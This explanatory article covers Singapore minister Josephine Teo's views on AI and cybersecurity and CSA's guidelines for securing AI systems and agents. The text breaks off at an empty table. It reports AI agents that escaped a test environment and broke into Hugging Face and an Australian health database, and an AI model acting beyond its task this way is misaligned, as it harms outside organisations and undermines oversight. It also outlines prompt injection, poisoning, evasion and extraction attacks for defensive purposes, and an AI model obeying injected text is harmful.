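# Josephine Teo on AI and cybersecurity in Singapore

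## Teo's role and her account of the threats from AI

Josephine Teo is Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information and heads the ministry of that name (MDDI). She is also Minister-in-charge of Cybersecurity and of the Smart Nation Group, which works on the country's digitalisation. Gwenda Fong (2026) greeted her by all these titles at a forum in July, in *Welcome Remarks by Ms Gwenda Fong, Chief Executive of CSA*. Teo was already in charge of cybersecurity when David Koh (2023) introduced her at the same forum three years earlier, in *Welcome Remarks by Mr David Koh, Commissioner of Cybersecurity and Chief Executive*. She was then also Minister for Communications and Information and Second Minister for Home Affairs.

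Koh and Fong have each led the Cyber Security Agency (CSA); Fong took over in mid-2026. The agency, founded in 2015, oversees Singapore's cybersecurity and works with the lead agency in each sector to protect critical information infrastructure (CII), meaning computer systems whose disruption could affect national security or essential services. It also writes guidance for companies, collects incident reports and publishes a yearly review of threats, the *Singapore Cyber Landscape*. CSA is part of the Prime Minister's Office, but Teo's ministry manages it (CSA, 2026).

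Several people therefore speak for the government on the subject. Tan Kiat How, Senior Minister of State in Teo's ministry, answers questions in Parliament and makes his own announcements. So does the coordinating minister for national security. K. Shanmugam held that post in October 2026, and Teo Chee Hean, then Senior Minister, held it two years earlier. SG101's *Singapore International Cyber Week 2024* (2024) quotes Teo Chee Hean's opening address to a CSA conference. He and Josephine Teo share a surname, so it is easy to credit one with the other's speeches.

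The government first announces much of its cybersecurity policy at that conference, Singapore International Cyber Week (SICW). CSA organises it every October for ministers, diplomats, engineers and companies. The tenth edition, in 2025, drew 13,000 people from more than 90 countries. For the eleventh, in 2026, CSA chose the theme "Cyber at a Crossroads" and put AI-enabled threats first among the changes it wanted governments to discuss.

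### Three problems under one name

"AI and cybersecurity" covers three problems that call for different remedies, and Teo has spoken about all of them.

People can use AI to attack ordinary computer systems by having a model write a phishing email, search software for weaknesses or carry out some of the steps of a break-in. CSA warned in June 2026 that AI agents, which plan and take actions through software tools with limited human supervision, could shorten attacks from days to hours and let less skilled people carry them out. It cited OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent tool that attackers had misused to break into the systems companies use to build software. Because these attacks target conventional networks, the defences are also largely conventional, such as patching, strong authentication and monitoring.

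People can also attack an AI system itself. They may tamper with the data a model learns from, feed it inputs designed to mislead it, or extract private information from it. Researchers call this adversarial machine learning. CSA is concerned that a weakness in an AI system can spread to anything the organisation has connected to it. Its voluntary Guidelines on Securing AI Systems, published in October 2024, address this problem.

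An AI agent can also cause damage that nobody intended, without any attacker, by misreading an instruction or pursuing a permitted goal by forbidden means. Keeping the network well patched only partly protects against this, because the agent may hold valid passwords. The remedies are to limit what the agent can access and to require a person's approval for certain actions.

The three threats can overlap in practice. In October 2026, Teo gave the example of an online shopping agent that reads malicious instructions on a website and then makes unwanted purchases or leaks personal details. This is both an attack on an AI system and a case of an agent acting against its user's wishes. Other mishaps fit none of the three categories. Tan told Parliament that month about an employee of Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore company, who used an AI-generated script to send emails and exposed the addresses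 of more than 95,000 customers.

### How AI entered her speeches

Teo's cybersecurity speeches first took up AI in the context of industrial systems. CSA runs a yearly forum on operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as power plants, waterworks and trains. At the forum on 22 August 2023, she said that AI and quantum computing were exciting but also made the threat landscape harder to navigate (Teo, 2023, *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Expert Panel*). *Singapore’s Teo highlights AI, quantum computing challenges, calls for embracing new perspectives* (Industrial Cyber, 2023) reports her saying that criminals were already using chatbots such as ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails in bulk, and that malware could use AI to change its behaviour and escape detection. She added that companies were already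 selling products that used machine learning to spot abnormal behaviour in control systems, an early outline of her 2026 argument that defenders can use AI as attackers do.

The theme did not grow steadily after that. At the 2024 forum, Teo (2024) opened *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Expert Panel* by remarking that OT does not make headlines as AI and quantum technology do. Two months later, on 14 October 2024, Teo (2024) said in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore International Cyber Week Summit* that the risks then occupying governments were cyber-espionage, ransomware and reliance on a few outside vendors. She then discussed new legislation, diplomacy at the United Nations, a regional response team for Southeast Asia and a fraud filter that CSA had built with Google for Android phones. She did not mention AI, although CSA issued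 its Guidelines that month.

Teo's summit address of 20 October 2025, *Welcome Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore International Cyber Week* (Teo, 2025), also left AI out. She spoke of state-sponsored attacks on defence, telecommunications and technology organisations, and of ransomware that had hit airports, supermarket chains and beer factories. She said almost eight in ten organisations in Singapore had suffered a cyberattack, most of them by criminals. Two days later, at the same conference, Teo (2025) named agentic AI as the first of two developments reshaping the world in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at HLP (AI)*. The audience probably explains the difference. The summit address was a dinner speech to ministers and foreign guests about international cooperation, while the later one opened a day for developers, security practitioners and policymakers. The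 summit speeches alone therefore make her interest in AI seem much more recent than it is.

AI agents became a central subject in 2026. In February, Teo (2026), in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Preparing to Monitor the Impacts*, recalled that agents had barely come up at the AI summit in Paris a year earlier. In May, at a conference on AI safety, she listed four worries for a small, open country: trust, cybersecurity, jobs, and dependence on a few foreign companies. On cybersecurity, Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, said AI was making attacks easier to carry out and harder to detect. She cited better phishing emails, imitated voices and automation at a larger scale, and pointed to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. Going further than in her earlier speeches, she said cyberattacks might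 be "just the tip of the iceberg" because experts were also warning of a loss of control over AI agents. She therefore discussed AI-enabled attacks and unintended harm by agents together under cybersecurity, but did not separately mention attacks on AI systems.

She gave her most detailed account of AI-enabled attacks at the OT forum on 22 July 2026. Teo (2026), in *Keynote address by Minister Josephine Teo at the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Expert*, argued that AI had overturned the old assumption that industrial systems are safe because they are complicated. Her evidence was a case that Dragos, an industrial security company, had documented at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attacker knew nothing about OT. Using commercial AI tools that were not the most sophisticated available, the attacker entered the utility's office network, found a server connected to the control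 systems, researched the vendor's documentation and generated login credentials for an automated attack. The attempt failed, but the case still supports her point fairly well, because the AI tools supplied the skill that used to be scarce.

Her other example supports her claim less. She said that sophisticated attackers were using AI to inflict greater harm, then described an attack on more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland in late December 2025. In her account, one attacker disrupted many sites at once, but she did not say what AI had contributed.

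### The posts of 2 October 2026

Teo set out her full argument in posts on Facebook and LinkedIn on 2 October 2026, after a series of incidents had made AI agents front-page news. Kenny Chee (2026) recounts them in *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, to complete a task. OpenAI had not intended the attack. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon reported that their own AI had hacked other organisations. On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached a database of the country's health system in June. A week later the research firm Transluce said that AI agents had tried and failed to hack a Canadian government website in May and June.

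Teo began by saying that "no single safeguard will be enough". She wanted stronger cyberdefences, clear limits on what AI can do, human oversight where appropriate, and the ability to test and monitor the technology as it changes. The other safeguards depend on testing, because a government that does not know what a model can do cannot judge which limits to set. Singapore does not build the leading models, so it has to learn about them together with the developers, outside testers and other countries' safety bodies.

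She then discussed deliberate misuse. Criminals can use powerful AI to find weaknesses in computer systems and to automate parts of an attack. She called the safeguards that developers of the most advanced models have against this important. But they are insufficient, because a malicious user can switch to a model that anyone may download and run. No company can refuse requests or see what the attacker is doing when the model runs on the attacker's own machine. Teo concluded that Singapore has "no better alternative" than to strengthen its own defences. CSA had already told organisations to patch vulnerabilities and to watch their networks for unusual behaviour.

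Teo wrote that defenders can use AI too, for instance to find their own vulnerabilities before attackers do. She added that organisations without the most advanced models can already improve their security with the tools available to them. This addresses the worry that attackers might have access to the best AI when their targets do not.

The last part concerns AI agents, which may misunderstand instructions, be misled by malicious information or take unwanted actions as they become more autonomous. Teo argues that the greater the potential impact of an action, the stronger the safeguards and human oversight should be. She referred readers to a governance framework for agentic AI that the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the regulator for media and telecommunications, had launched in January. The framework advises organisations to monitor what their agents do and to require human approval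 for high-risk tasks.

The incidents fit Teo's argument less neatly than their timing suggests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian health database came from a leading developer, the kind of company whose safeguards she called important, rather than from criminals using downloaded models. Her reason for doubting those safeguards, that attackers can go elsewhere, therefore does not explain these cases. Her conclusion still holds, and the incidents may strengthen it, because an intrusion by a stray agent looks much like any other to the affected organisation, and patching a server protects against both.

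### Testing the argument

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that models attackers can download trail the best closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity. This supports Teo's account and means that developers' safeguards give defenders about half a year. That is useful to an organisation that patches in weeks but of little use to one that takes years to replace equipment.

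Attackers can also get round the safeguards without downloading a model. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" from September 2026 in attacks by people using AI agents. Some of these attackers ran cheap open models, and others bought illicitly resold access to models. An attacker who buys access to a closed model does not have to wait out Epoch AI's six months, although the developer can detect the use and cut it off.

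The British centre also judged the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This is the best evidence for the central step in Teo's reasoning, from weak safeguards to stronger defences. If it holds in Singapore, CSA's basic advice on patching and monitoring is right for now.

It is much less certain that this will remain enough. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. This one imitated a company with hardened systems and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research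 in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra did it at a median cost of $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than planned, so the result is not a forecast of what would happen to a well-run bank. It does show that hardening alone no longer keeps out the best models. If Epoch AI's gap stays the same, people will be able to download models of similar ability by about the middle of 2027.

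In July, Teo told the OT forum that some attacks will succeed whatever operators do, so operators must also detect intrusions, respond and recover. The British test did not include those activities. She also conceded that in most OT environments, operators can see little of what is happening on their own systems, so an attacker may have been inside for weeks before anyone notices. Operators with so little visibility are still some way from being able to defend their systems actively.

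Defenders can manage without the most advanced models against an attacker who has only an open model, since they can run the same model and look for the same flaws. Against an attacker with a better model, their tools may miss what the attacker finds. After a US order barred foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, Kenneth Tiong, a member of Parliament, asked how far behind the frontier Singapore could safely be. The ministry began its reply of 7 July 2026 by granting that access to frontier models is helpful for specific uses, such as advanced research (MDDI, 2026). Teo said in July that AI-assisted security work can compress months of testing into days, and that the bottleneck has moved from discovering weaknesses to acting on them. Defenders have to fix every flaw, often on equipment that cannot go offline, because an attacker needs only one that still works.

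Teo's rule of proportion for agents has a weakness, because someone has to estimate an action's potential impact before the agent takes it. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents were working on a task inside a test, and the harm came by a route that OpenAI had not foreseen. Human approval for high-risk tasks helps only if people recognise the risk in time. Teo has acknowledged the difficulty, saying at an IBM event on 21 July that the errors and safety issues of agentic AI are "honestly not completely well understood", according to Singapore Law Watch.

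Official figures up to the end of 2025 show little sign of a surge in AI-enabled attacks in Singapore. CSA's *Singapore Cyber Landscape 2025/2026* counts about 4,800 reported phishing attempts in 2025, 21 percent fewer than the year before. Reported ransomware cases rose from 159 to 165. The number of infected systems rose by 142 percent to 284,300, but CSA attributed this mainly to persistent malicious infrastructure and its own improved detection of hijacked devices. CSA judged 13 percent of the phishing scams it analysed for 2023 likely to be AI-generated, according to The Star's *13% of phishing scams analysed likely to be AI-generated* (2024). For 2024, it found AI-generated content in 12 percent of phishing emails, according to Clyde & Co's *CSA's Singapore Cyber Landscape 2024/2025 Report* (2025).

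These numbers are weak evidence in either direction. Xinhua's *Singapore reports decline in phishing cases but warns figures may understate threat* (2026) reports that CSA thinks the phishing count is too low, because many people report an attempt only if they lose money. Recipients are also less likely to recognise and report a well-made AI lure. All the figures predate the models that alarmed Teo in May 2026.

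On 13 November 2026 CSA said that the average monthly number of reported incidents since September was three times the average for January to August. According to Xinhua's *Singapore sees reported cyber incidents triple since September* (2026), the agency described the attacks as opportunistic and of a kind seen worldwide, with some coming through compromised suppliers, and saw no sign of a coordinated campaign against Singapore. The agency said that attackers' growing use of AI could further speed up the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses, but it did not attribute the tripling to AI. The timing matches the rise that the British centre connected with AI agents, which makes a common cause plausible.

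No such rise is visible in harm by unsupervised agents. In a written reply to Parliament on 6 October, Teo said that no Singapore government agency had received a report of a cyberattack involving one. AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026) sets that reply beside the Australian case, which shows that it offers little reassurance. The agent got into the Australian system in June, but OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the authorities only weeks later, so an Australian minister could have given the same answer in good faith in July. In Parliament the next day, Alex Yam, another member, asked whether AI developers have to notify Singapore of such incidents. Tan said he welcomed companies that take responsibility, but that Singapore and its organisations, above all those that run critical infrastructure, were responsible for finding intrusions themselves.

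## The 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems

Tan's answer, that organisations must look after their own systems, matches the approach CSA had taken two years earlier to attacks on AI itself. In October 2024 the agency published two documents for system owners, the organisations that adopt AI systems and are responsible for them. CSA's *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024) contains voluntary principles, and a Companion Guide lists practical controls that owners can choose from. Josephine Teo launched neither document, and two of her colleagues explained them publicly.

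CSA started from other countries' work, endorsing guidelines on secure AI development by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in November 2023. On 3 July 2024 Janil Puthucheary, then a Senior Minister of State in Teo's ministry, told Singapore's Association of Information Security Professionals (AiSP) that CSA would soon release its own "Technical Guidelines" for comment. In *Opening Address by SMS Janil Puthucheary at the AiSP AI Security Summit*, Puthucheary (2024) said they would be voluntary and offer practical measures. When CSA opened the consultation on 31 July, it had dropped "technical" from the title and split the material into the Guidelines and a Companion Guide. CSA's *Public Consultation on Securing AI Systems* (2024) describes the Guidelines as "evergreen principles" and the Companion Guide as the source of practical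 measures.

The consultation closed on 15 September. CSA received 28 submissions from AI and technology companies, cybersecurity firms and professional associations, according to its *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). One respondent, the software industry group BSA, posted its comments as *Singapore* (2024). CSA said the feedback helped it give clearer advice and bring the text closer to international standards. Its description of the respondents emphasises companies that sell technology, and does not list as a category organisations such as hospitals, banks and shops, which would have to apply the advice to systems they buy.

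Teo Chee Hean announced the finished documents on 15 October 2024, at the opening ceremony of that year's SICW. Puthucheary explained them the next day in a speech, "Can AI be Secure?". In *Keynote Address by SMS Janil Puthucheary at the SICW High Level Panel*, Puthucheary (2024) said that attackers can plant backdoors in open-source AI components, manipulate a finished model, extract data from it or attack the ordinary software around it. He also worried about systemic risk, because a failure in key AI infrastructure could cut off many companies at once from models they had built their work around. His main reason for acting was that people will not use AI if they have to worry constantly about such risks.

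CSA named four outside sources for the documents: the British and American guidelines, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and a top-ten list of machine-learning security risks from OWASP, a volunteer community concerned with software security. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, which draws on real incidents, demonstrations by security teams and academic work.

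### Threats to an AI system

CSA sorts the threats into two groups. The first is classical risks, which any software faces, such as a break-in, a compromised supplier or an outage. The second is adversarial machine learning, which takes up the last four rows of the table.

| Threat | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain compromise | An attacker tampers with a model, dataset or software library that the owner obtains from outside | A company downloads a free model with malware hidden in its parameters |
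| Loss of service | An attack or fault takes down the cloud service or data centre on which the AI depends | A flood of traffic disables a cloud provider, and a shop's AI ordering system stops |
| Data poisoning | An attacker alters the training data to control the model's behaviour | Someone slips fraudulent payments, labelled as genuine, into the data for a fraud detector |
| Evasion | An attacker crafts an input that makes a trained model do its task wrongly | Small changes to a speed-limit sign cause a car's vision system to misread it |
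| Inference | An attacker probes a model to learn about the data behind it | Repeated queries reveal that a hospital trained its model on a particular patient's record |
| Extraction | An attacker collects enough answers from a model to build a copy | A competitor queries a paid model thousands of times and trains its own on the replies |

Puthucheary told AiSP that researchers at the security company McAfee had carried out the speed-sign attack on Mobileye, a system Tesla formerly used. He also said that MIT researchers had printed a plastic turtle that an AI system mistook for a rifle from several angles, and that people could manipulate ChatGPT into reproducing names, addresses and phone numbers from its training data. In his most serious case, which involved no attacker, AI researchers at Microsoft who meant to share a dataset accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data, including passwords,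 private keys and more than 30,000 Teams messages.

These examples show that the attacks are possible, but none is a crime against an AI model, and they give little idea of how often anyone outside a laboratory was attempting such attacks in 2024. In the Guidelines, CSA mentions real incidents in which people crafted inputs to trick AI systems, but it does not name any.

CSA's scheme has no separate row for prompt injection, the attack that now most worries chatbot owners. An attacker words a request, or hides text in a document the model will read, so that the model ignores its instructions. This resembles evasion because the attacker manipulates the input without changing the model. The annex to the Guidelines reproduces MITRE's matrix, which divides an attack into fourteen stages from reconnaissance to final damage. Prompt injection appears under four of them: getting in, staying in, gaining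 further privileges and avoiding detection. Its risks therefore go beyond making a chatbot say something rude.

### Why hardening the model is not enough

Hardening a model means making it more resistant to manipulation, for instance by training it on hostile inputs or giving it firmer instructions. CSA says this is insufficient on its own, and the cases above show fairly clearly why. The Microsoft researchers' mistake concerned storage and access rights, so hardening the model would not have prevented it. Attacks that use a stolen password or a poisoned software library also bypass the model. MITRE's matrix includes both attacks specific to AI and conventional ones, such as phishing and the use of valid accounts, because an intruder will use whichever is easier.

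Conventional security, in turn, can miss attacks on the model itself. A firewall lets an evasion attack through because the input arrives by the permitted route in the permitted format and is hostile only in its effect on the model. CSA therefore wants owners to secure the whole system, including whatever the AI connects to, throughout its life.

In January 2025, Loh Chee Keong, CSA's lead consultant for AI security, gave practitioners a further reason in *Securing AI Systems* (Loh, 2025). Loh said that a model's behaviour can be probabilistic, which makes outcomes hard to predict or reproduce, and that its performance may decline as the data around it change. Loh concluded that owners could manage the risks but not eliminate them.

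### The risk assessment and the life cycle

CSA's method begins with a four-step risk assessment. The owner first identifies the security risks to the AI system, using established practice or the organisation's existing risk framework. It then decides which risks to tackle first, based on their level, their impact and the resources available. Next, it chooses and applies controls, of which Loh counts 51 possible ones in the Companion Guide. Finally, it reviews the remaining risk and decides whether to reduce it further or accept it.

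Most organisations of any size already do something similar. Loh said an existing risk framework could cover every step except the choice of controls. CSA recommends repeating the assessment more often than for conventional software, because an AI system learns from data and its behaviour can change without anyone rewriting the code. The method sets no minimum level of security, so a company with a small budget can follow all four steps in good faith and still accept a large risk at the end.

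The Guidelines then make fourteen recommendations across five stages of a system's life. During planning and design, CSA advises organisations to train everyone involved, including senior leaders, and to carry out the security risk assessment before they commit themselves.

**Development** has four recommendations:

- Secure the supply chain. The owner should check that suppliers follow recognised standards and examine what they provide, for example with a software bill of materials, which is a list of a program's components.
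- Weigh security when choosing a model. A complex model whose workings nobody can explain is harder to check, and one trained on sensitive data has more to leak.
- Keep track of AI assets and protect them. These include prompts, logs and past assessments as well as models and data.
- Secure the development environment through access controls, logging, safe default settings and separation from other systems.

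At **deployment**, the owner should protect the live environment in much the same way, with the addition of firewalls. The owner should also have a plan for incidents, which CSA says range from a malfunctioning chatbot to disruption of critical infrastructure, and should release a system only after suitable security tests. CSA's launch announcement mentions red-teaming here, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would.

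Four more recommendations concern **operations and maintenance**. Owners should monitor the system's inputs, and monitor its outputs and behaviour for signs of intrusion or data drift, which occurs when the data the system receives no longer resemble its training data. They should treat each update to the model or its data as a change that may bring new risks. They should give users a way to report weaknesses, since monitoring will miss some. At the **end of life**, CSA recommends destroying data and models securely, because a discarded model may still hold confidential information from its training.

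About ten of the fourteen would suit any software. The ones specific to AI mainly concern the choice of model, the monitoring of inputs and behaviour, and the handling of updates and continuous learning. This is consistent with CSA's view that AI security comes on top of ordinary security, and it also matters for the debate over whether such advice should be voluntary.

### A chatbot from start to finish

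The Companion Guide contains checklists for each stage and detailed walkthroughs, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm commentary on the consultation draft. Loh used a chatbot as an example to show practitioners how an owner would apply the guide. The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it looks up relevant passages in a collection of documents, in this case from official websites, and bases its replies on them. The owner subscribed to the model through a cloud provider.

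The three main risks in the assessment were prompt injection by a user, a model or documents from a bad source, and a flood of requests that could stop the service from working. Loh did not rank them, but prompt injection seems the most serious in this setting, because a chatbot that an attacker has induced to give false official advice could do real harm. Theft of the documents hardly matters, since they are already public.

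To secure the supply chain, the owner chose a cloud provider it trusted and took documents only from official sites. It recorded both choices in a model card, a short document that describes a model and its tests. It also limited how often users could send requests, to guard against flooding.

Prompt injection needed several controls. The owner wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's question, to set the boundaries for its answers. Before release, the owner tested the chatbot with ordinary questions, complex questions about its subject, and problematic inputs that might be unrelated to that subject. It placed a gateway in front of the model to detect and filter injection attempts. The system manager regularly reviewed the logs for strange answers, including those that followed an injection the other controls had missed.

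That last control is needed because the earlier ones will sometimes fail. Log review finds a bad answer only after a user has received it, so some people may still get false information before the manager notices. An owner could reasonably accept this risk for a chatbot that only repeats public information, provided that the manager reads the logs often enough and the chatbot directs people elsewhere for important decisions.

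Some risk also remains with the supplier. At the same meeting as Loh, Wong Onn Chee, who co-leads OWASP's Singapore chapter, told users of closed models that they were "at the mercy of" the vendor on supply-chain weaknesses. The chatbot's owner can check the provider's reputation but not the training data. Wong's talk also gave reason to doubt the system prompt as a control, because OWASP advises against using it for security and wants safeguards that work independently of the model. The gateway in Loh's example is such a safeguard, so an owner who can afford only one of the two should probably buy the gateway.

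The answer changes if the owner connects the same chatbot to its internal files. Wong imagined an intern asking for a sample financial report based on the latest one the chief financial officer had approved. Unless the system checks what each user may see, the chatbot could reveal confidential figures without any attack. Strict access rights would then be the top priority on the list, and being able to review logs after a leak would not be a good reason to accept the risk.

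### What the documents leave out

Loh divided the field into AI as a tool for defenders, AI as a threat and AI as a target. The Guidelines deal only with AI as a target. CSA excludes AI safety, fairness, transparency and inclusion from their scope, along with AI-enabled malware, disinformation and scams that use deepfakes. The Guidelines therefore address only one of the three problems Teo has discussed, attacks on AI systems, and leave out AI-enabled attacks and harm that an agent causes unprompted.

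The boundary is less clear in practice. CSA also excludes "cybersecurity risks introduced by AI systems", yet warns in its introduction that adopting AI can introduce such risks to a company's other systems. It acknowledges that some of its recommendations overlap with the excluded subjects. For example, monitoring a model's behaviour may reveal a fault as easily as an attack. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of AI policies. In its entry for the document, *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2026), the OECD lists it under "AI Safety" but notes that AI safety is out of scope.

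### Should the advice be voluntary?

CSA says it did not make the Guidelines mandatory because organisations use AI in such different ways that no single set of controls would suit them all, and because the field is so young that the controls keep changing. Puthucheary likewise called the Companion Guide a resource for a "nascent space" that was "not meant to be prescriptive". In its *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024), CSA promises to update both documents as the field develops, which is quicker than amending a law. Baker McKenzie welcomed the drafts as evidence of a collaborative and proactive approach.

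Later events support the second reason. CSA issued a draft addendum on AI agents only a year after the Guidelines, so a binding list of controls from 2024 would soon have had a large gap. A binding law also doesn't necessarily protect people sooner. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024, but the EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

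But the newness of the field is a weaker reason for keeping the whole list voluntary than CSA suggests. Much of the list consists of access controls, incident plans and supplier checks, which are decades old. A government could require those and leave newer measures, such as filters for prompt injection, to the owner's judgment. Singapore chose not to do this through the Guidelines, even for systems whose failure would hurt many people, though owners of critical infrastructure have separate duties under the Cybersecurity Act.

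Puthucheary's own point about systemic risk is also a reason not to rely on goodwill. If an insecure AI service fails and its customers bear most of the loss, the company that runs it has too little reason to pay for security. He said healthcare and some other fields need a higher standard. Loh said CSA plans to tailor controls for higher-risk uses to the requirements of particular sectors, which would partly answer this objection if regulators enforced those controls.

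The guidelines are also too tentative about logging. CSA says owners "may wish to" log the inputs to their AI systems, and explains that outside providers may not do so for privacy reasons. Without those records, an owner may be unable to work out how an attacker manipulated the model. Logging is one of the less expensive recommendations and one of the most useful after an incident.

Assigning responsibility is harder, because the Guidelines address system owners, many of whom rent a model they cannot inspect. Making the Guidelines compulsory for owners would not by itself oblige a foreign developer to reveal how it trained its model. A companion publication, the *Discussion Paper on Securing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) by CSA and Resaro, a Singaporean company that tests AI, treats security as a shared task and considers what each party should contribute. It proposes work on governance,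 technical tools, research and talent.

Evidence that companies have adopted the Guidelines is lacking. The OECD listed them as active in May 2026, which means only that CSA had not withdrawn them. They have had some influence abroad. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists both Singapore documents as references. That code is also voluntary. The Guidelines do not require organisations to report whether they follow them, so CSA would have to ask companies directly to find out whether voluntary advice is enough.

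## Securing AI agents

A year after the Guidelines, CSA extended its advice to AI agents. This time Josephine Teo made the announcement, telling SICW on 22 October 2025 that the agency was releasing a draft supplement for public comment (CSA, 2025, *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners In Securing Agentic AI System*). CSA published the final version, the Addendum, on 17 June 2026.

### Teo's case for testing agents

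Teo's speech was about governing a technology before anyone can fully predict its effects. She said the EU and South Korea had comprehensive AI laws, but that requirements such as transparency and human oversight are hard to meet when agents make their own decisions. In the United States, NIST was developing testing standards for agents rather than detailed rules. The UK AI Security Institute had built toolkits for testing agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes should do little damage. Teo said nobody knows whether passing such a test "guarantees good behaviour as the agents learn and evolve".

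She had good reason for that doubt. An agent's behaviour depends on its tools, what it has stored from earlier tasks and what it encounters while working. All of these can change after a test, even if the model stays the same.

Teo proposed three objectives for governments. They should build citizens' trust through assurance, meaning evidence that a system works as intended, and "not necessarily control all the instances" in which people deploy agents. They need that evidence before agents spread widely, because afterwards may be too late. The tests must also hold up in real use, so she wanted safe spaces for experiments. Finally, she said governments must act in time, because they had waited too long on scams, online harms and misinformation.

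Teo's doubt about tests affects the first objective more than she acknowledged. If passing a test is a poor guide to how an agent will behave a year later, the assurance citizens receive at launch gradually loses its value. The owner has to keep gathering evidence by monitoring the agent at work, and be able to restrict it when the evidence shows a problem.

Singapore was pursuing four lines of work. The first was mapping risks. The Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which builds the state's digital services, had launched an Agentic Risk and Capability Framework that year. It breaks an agent down into components and capabilities, identifies the risks of each and prescribes safeguards. For practical testing, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) offered developers a set of open tools called AI Verify. It had added Project Moonshot for generative AI, which uses standard benchmarks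 and red-teaming to check for made-up answers and harmful content. Teo said Singapore was adapting these tools for agents.

The government was also learning from trials in a sandbox that GovTech runs with Google Cloud. Agencies under Teo's ministry can use it to try Google's latest agents, assess the risks, develop safeguards and share the lessons with other practitioners in Singapore. Teo expected failures in the trials to show which guardrails an agent needs. Officials get early experience with advanced products, but the agents all come from Google, which has a commercial interest in the result. Some lessons will not apply to agents that companies assemble from other parts.

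The last line of work was to keep safeguards proportionate to the risk in each sector. Teo said financial decisions that affect people's livelihoods get more scrutiny than entertainment recommendations, and medical diagnoses need more validation than logistics. She summed up the principle as "the higher the autonomy, the stronger the assurance needed". A year later, in her posts of October 2026, she tied the strength of safeguards to the potential impact of an action instead. The later wording is better because a highly autonomous agent that sorts a photo archive is fairly harmless, while one with little autonomy can still empty an account by making a single bank transfer on request.

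"Most importantly, humans remain ultimately responsible," Teo said. This principle stops a company from blaming its software, but it doesn't specify who is responsible. That could include the developer, the vendor, the company that deployed the agent and the employee who approved its action. Teo had asked earlier in the speech who is accountable when an agent malfunctions, but she did not give a fuller answer.

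### Where an agent is open to attack

CSA wrote the Addendum for system owners to read alongside the Guidelines and Companion Guide. Baker McKenzie divides the threats the Addendum covers into ordinary cybersecurity risks, risks that an agent inherits from the language model inside it, and risks that come with being an agent. The main risks in the last group are rogue actions, in which the agent does something unintended or harmful, and the disclosure of sensitive data to an attacker who has manipulated the agent.

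Loh's chatbot answered questions from public documents, so a successful attack could make it give a wrong answer. Its owner might now turn it into an agent by letting it send emails, look up customer records and remember past conversations, and these abilities bring new risks.

An agent's new tools let it act on text. They also bring in text from outside, such as emails and web pages, which gives attackers more opportunities for prompt injection. If the agent has memory, it may store a false statement as a fact and rely on it weeks later in a different task, when the mistake is hard to trace to its source.

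An agent's permissions determine how much harm it can do. The agent logs in with valid credentials, so other systems treat its requests as authorised. If it has more access than the task requires, someone who manipulates it can obtain records they could not have opened themselves. Because the agent works autonomously, nobody may notice until it has finished. Even without an attacker, small failures add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 82 percent of the time, if the errors are independent.

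CSA excludes AI safety from the Addendum's scope, as it did with the Guidelines. This is somewhat inconsistent with its concern about rogue actions, which agents can take without being attacked, as several did in 2026. Narrow access rights limit the damage whether or not there is an attacker.

### How an owner maps the risks

The Addendum keeps the Guidelines' method and adds several steps for agents. The system's owner assesses how autonomous it is, then performs threat modelling, which means working out where an attacker could do harm. The owner also identifies the risks of each action the agent can take and chooses controls to match. CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) recommends mapping the agent's workflow for this purpose.

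A map of an agent's workflow shows each step of a task, the information that enters it, the tools the agent uses and the systems it can change. The owner can then apply taint tracing, a software security technique that marks information from untrusted sources as tainted and follows it through the workflow. The workflow needs a control wherever tainted information can reach an important action without passing a check.

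This is more useful than a general list of threats because it helps the owner decide where to spend money. A web page may need no special protection if it only influences the wording of a summary, but it needs a lot if that summary determines whether a payment goes out.

Baker McKenzie lists the main types of control, which range from supply chain security to continuous logging. Spread over the five life-cycle stages of the Guidelines, they come to roughly this for an agent:

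| Stage | What the owner does | Why it matters for an agent |
|---|---|---|
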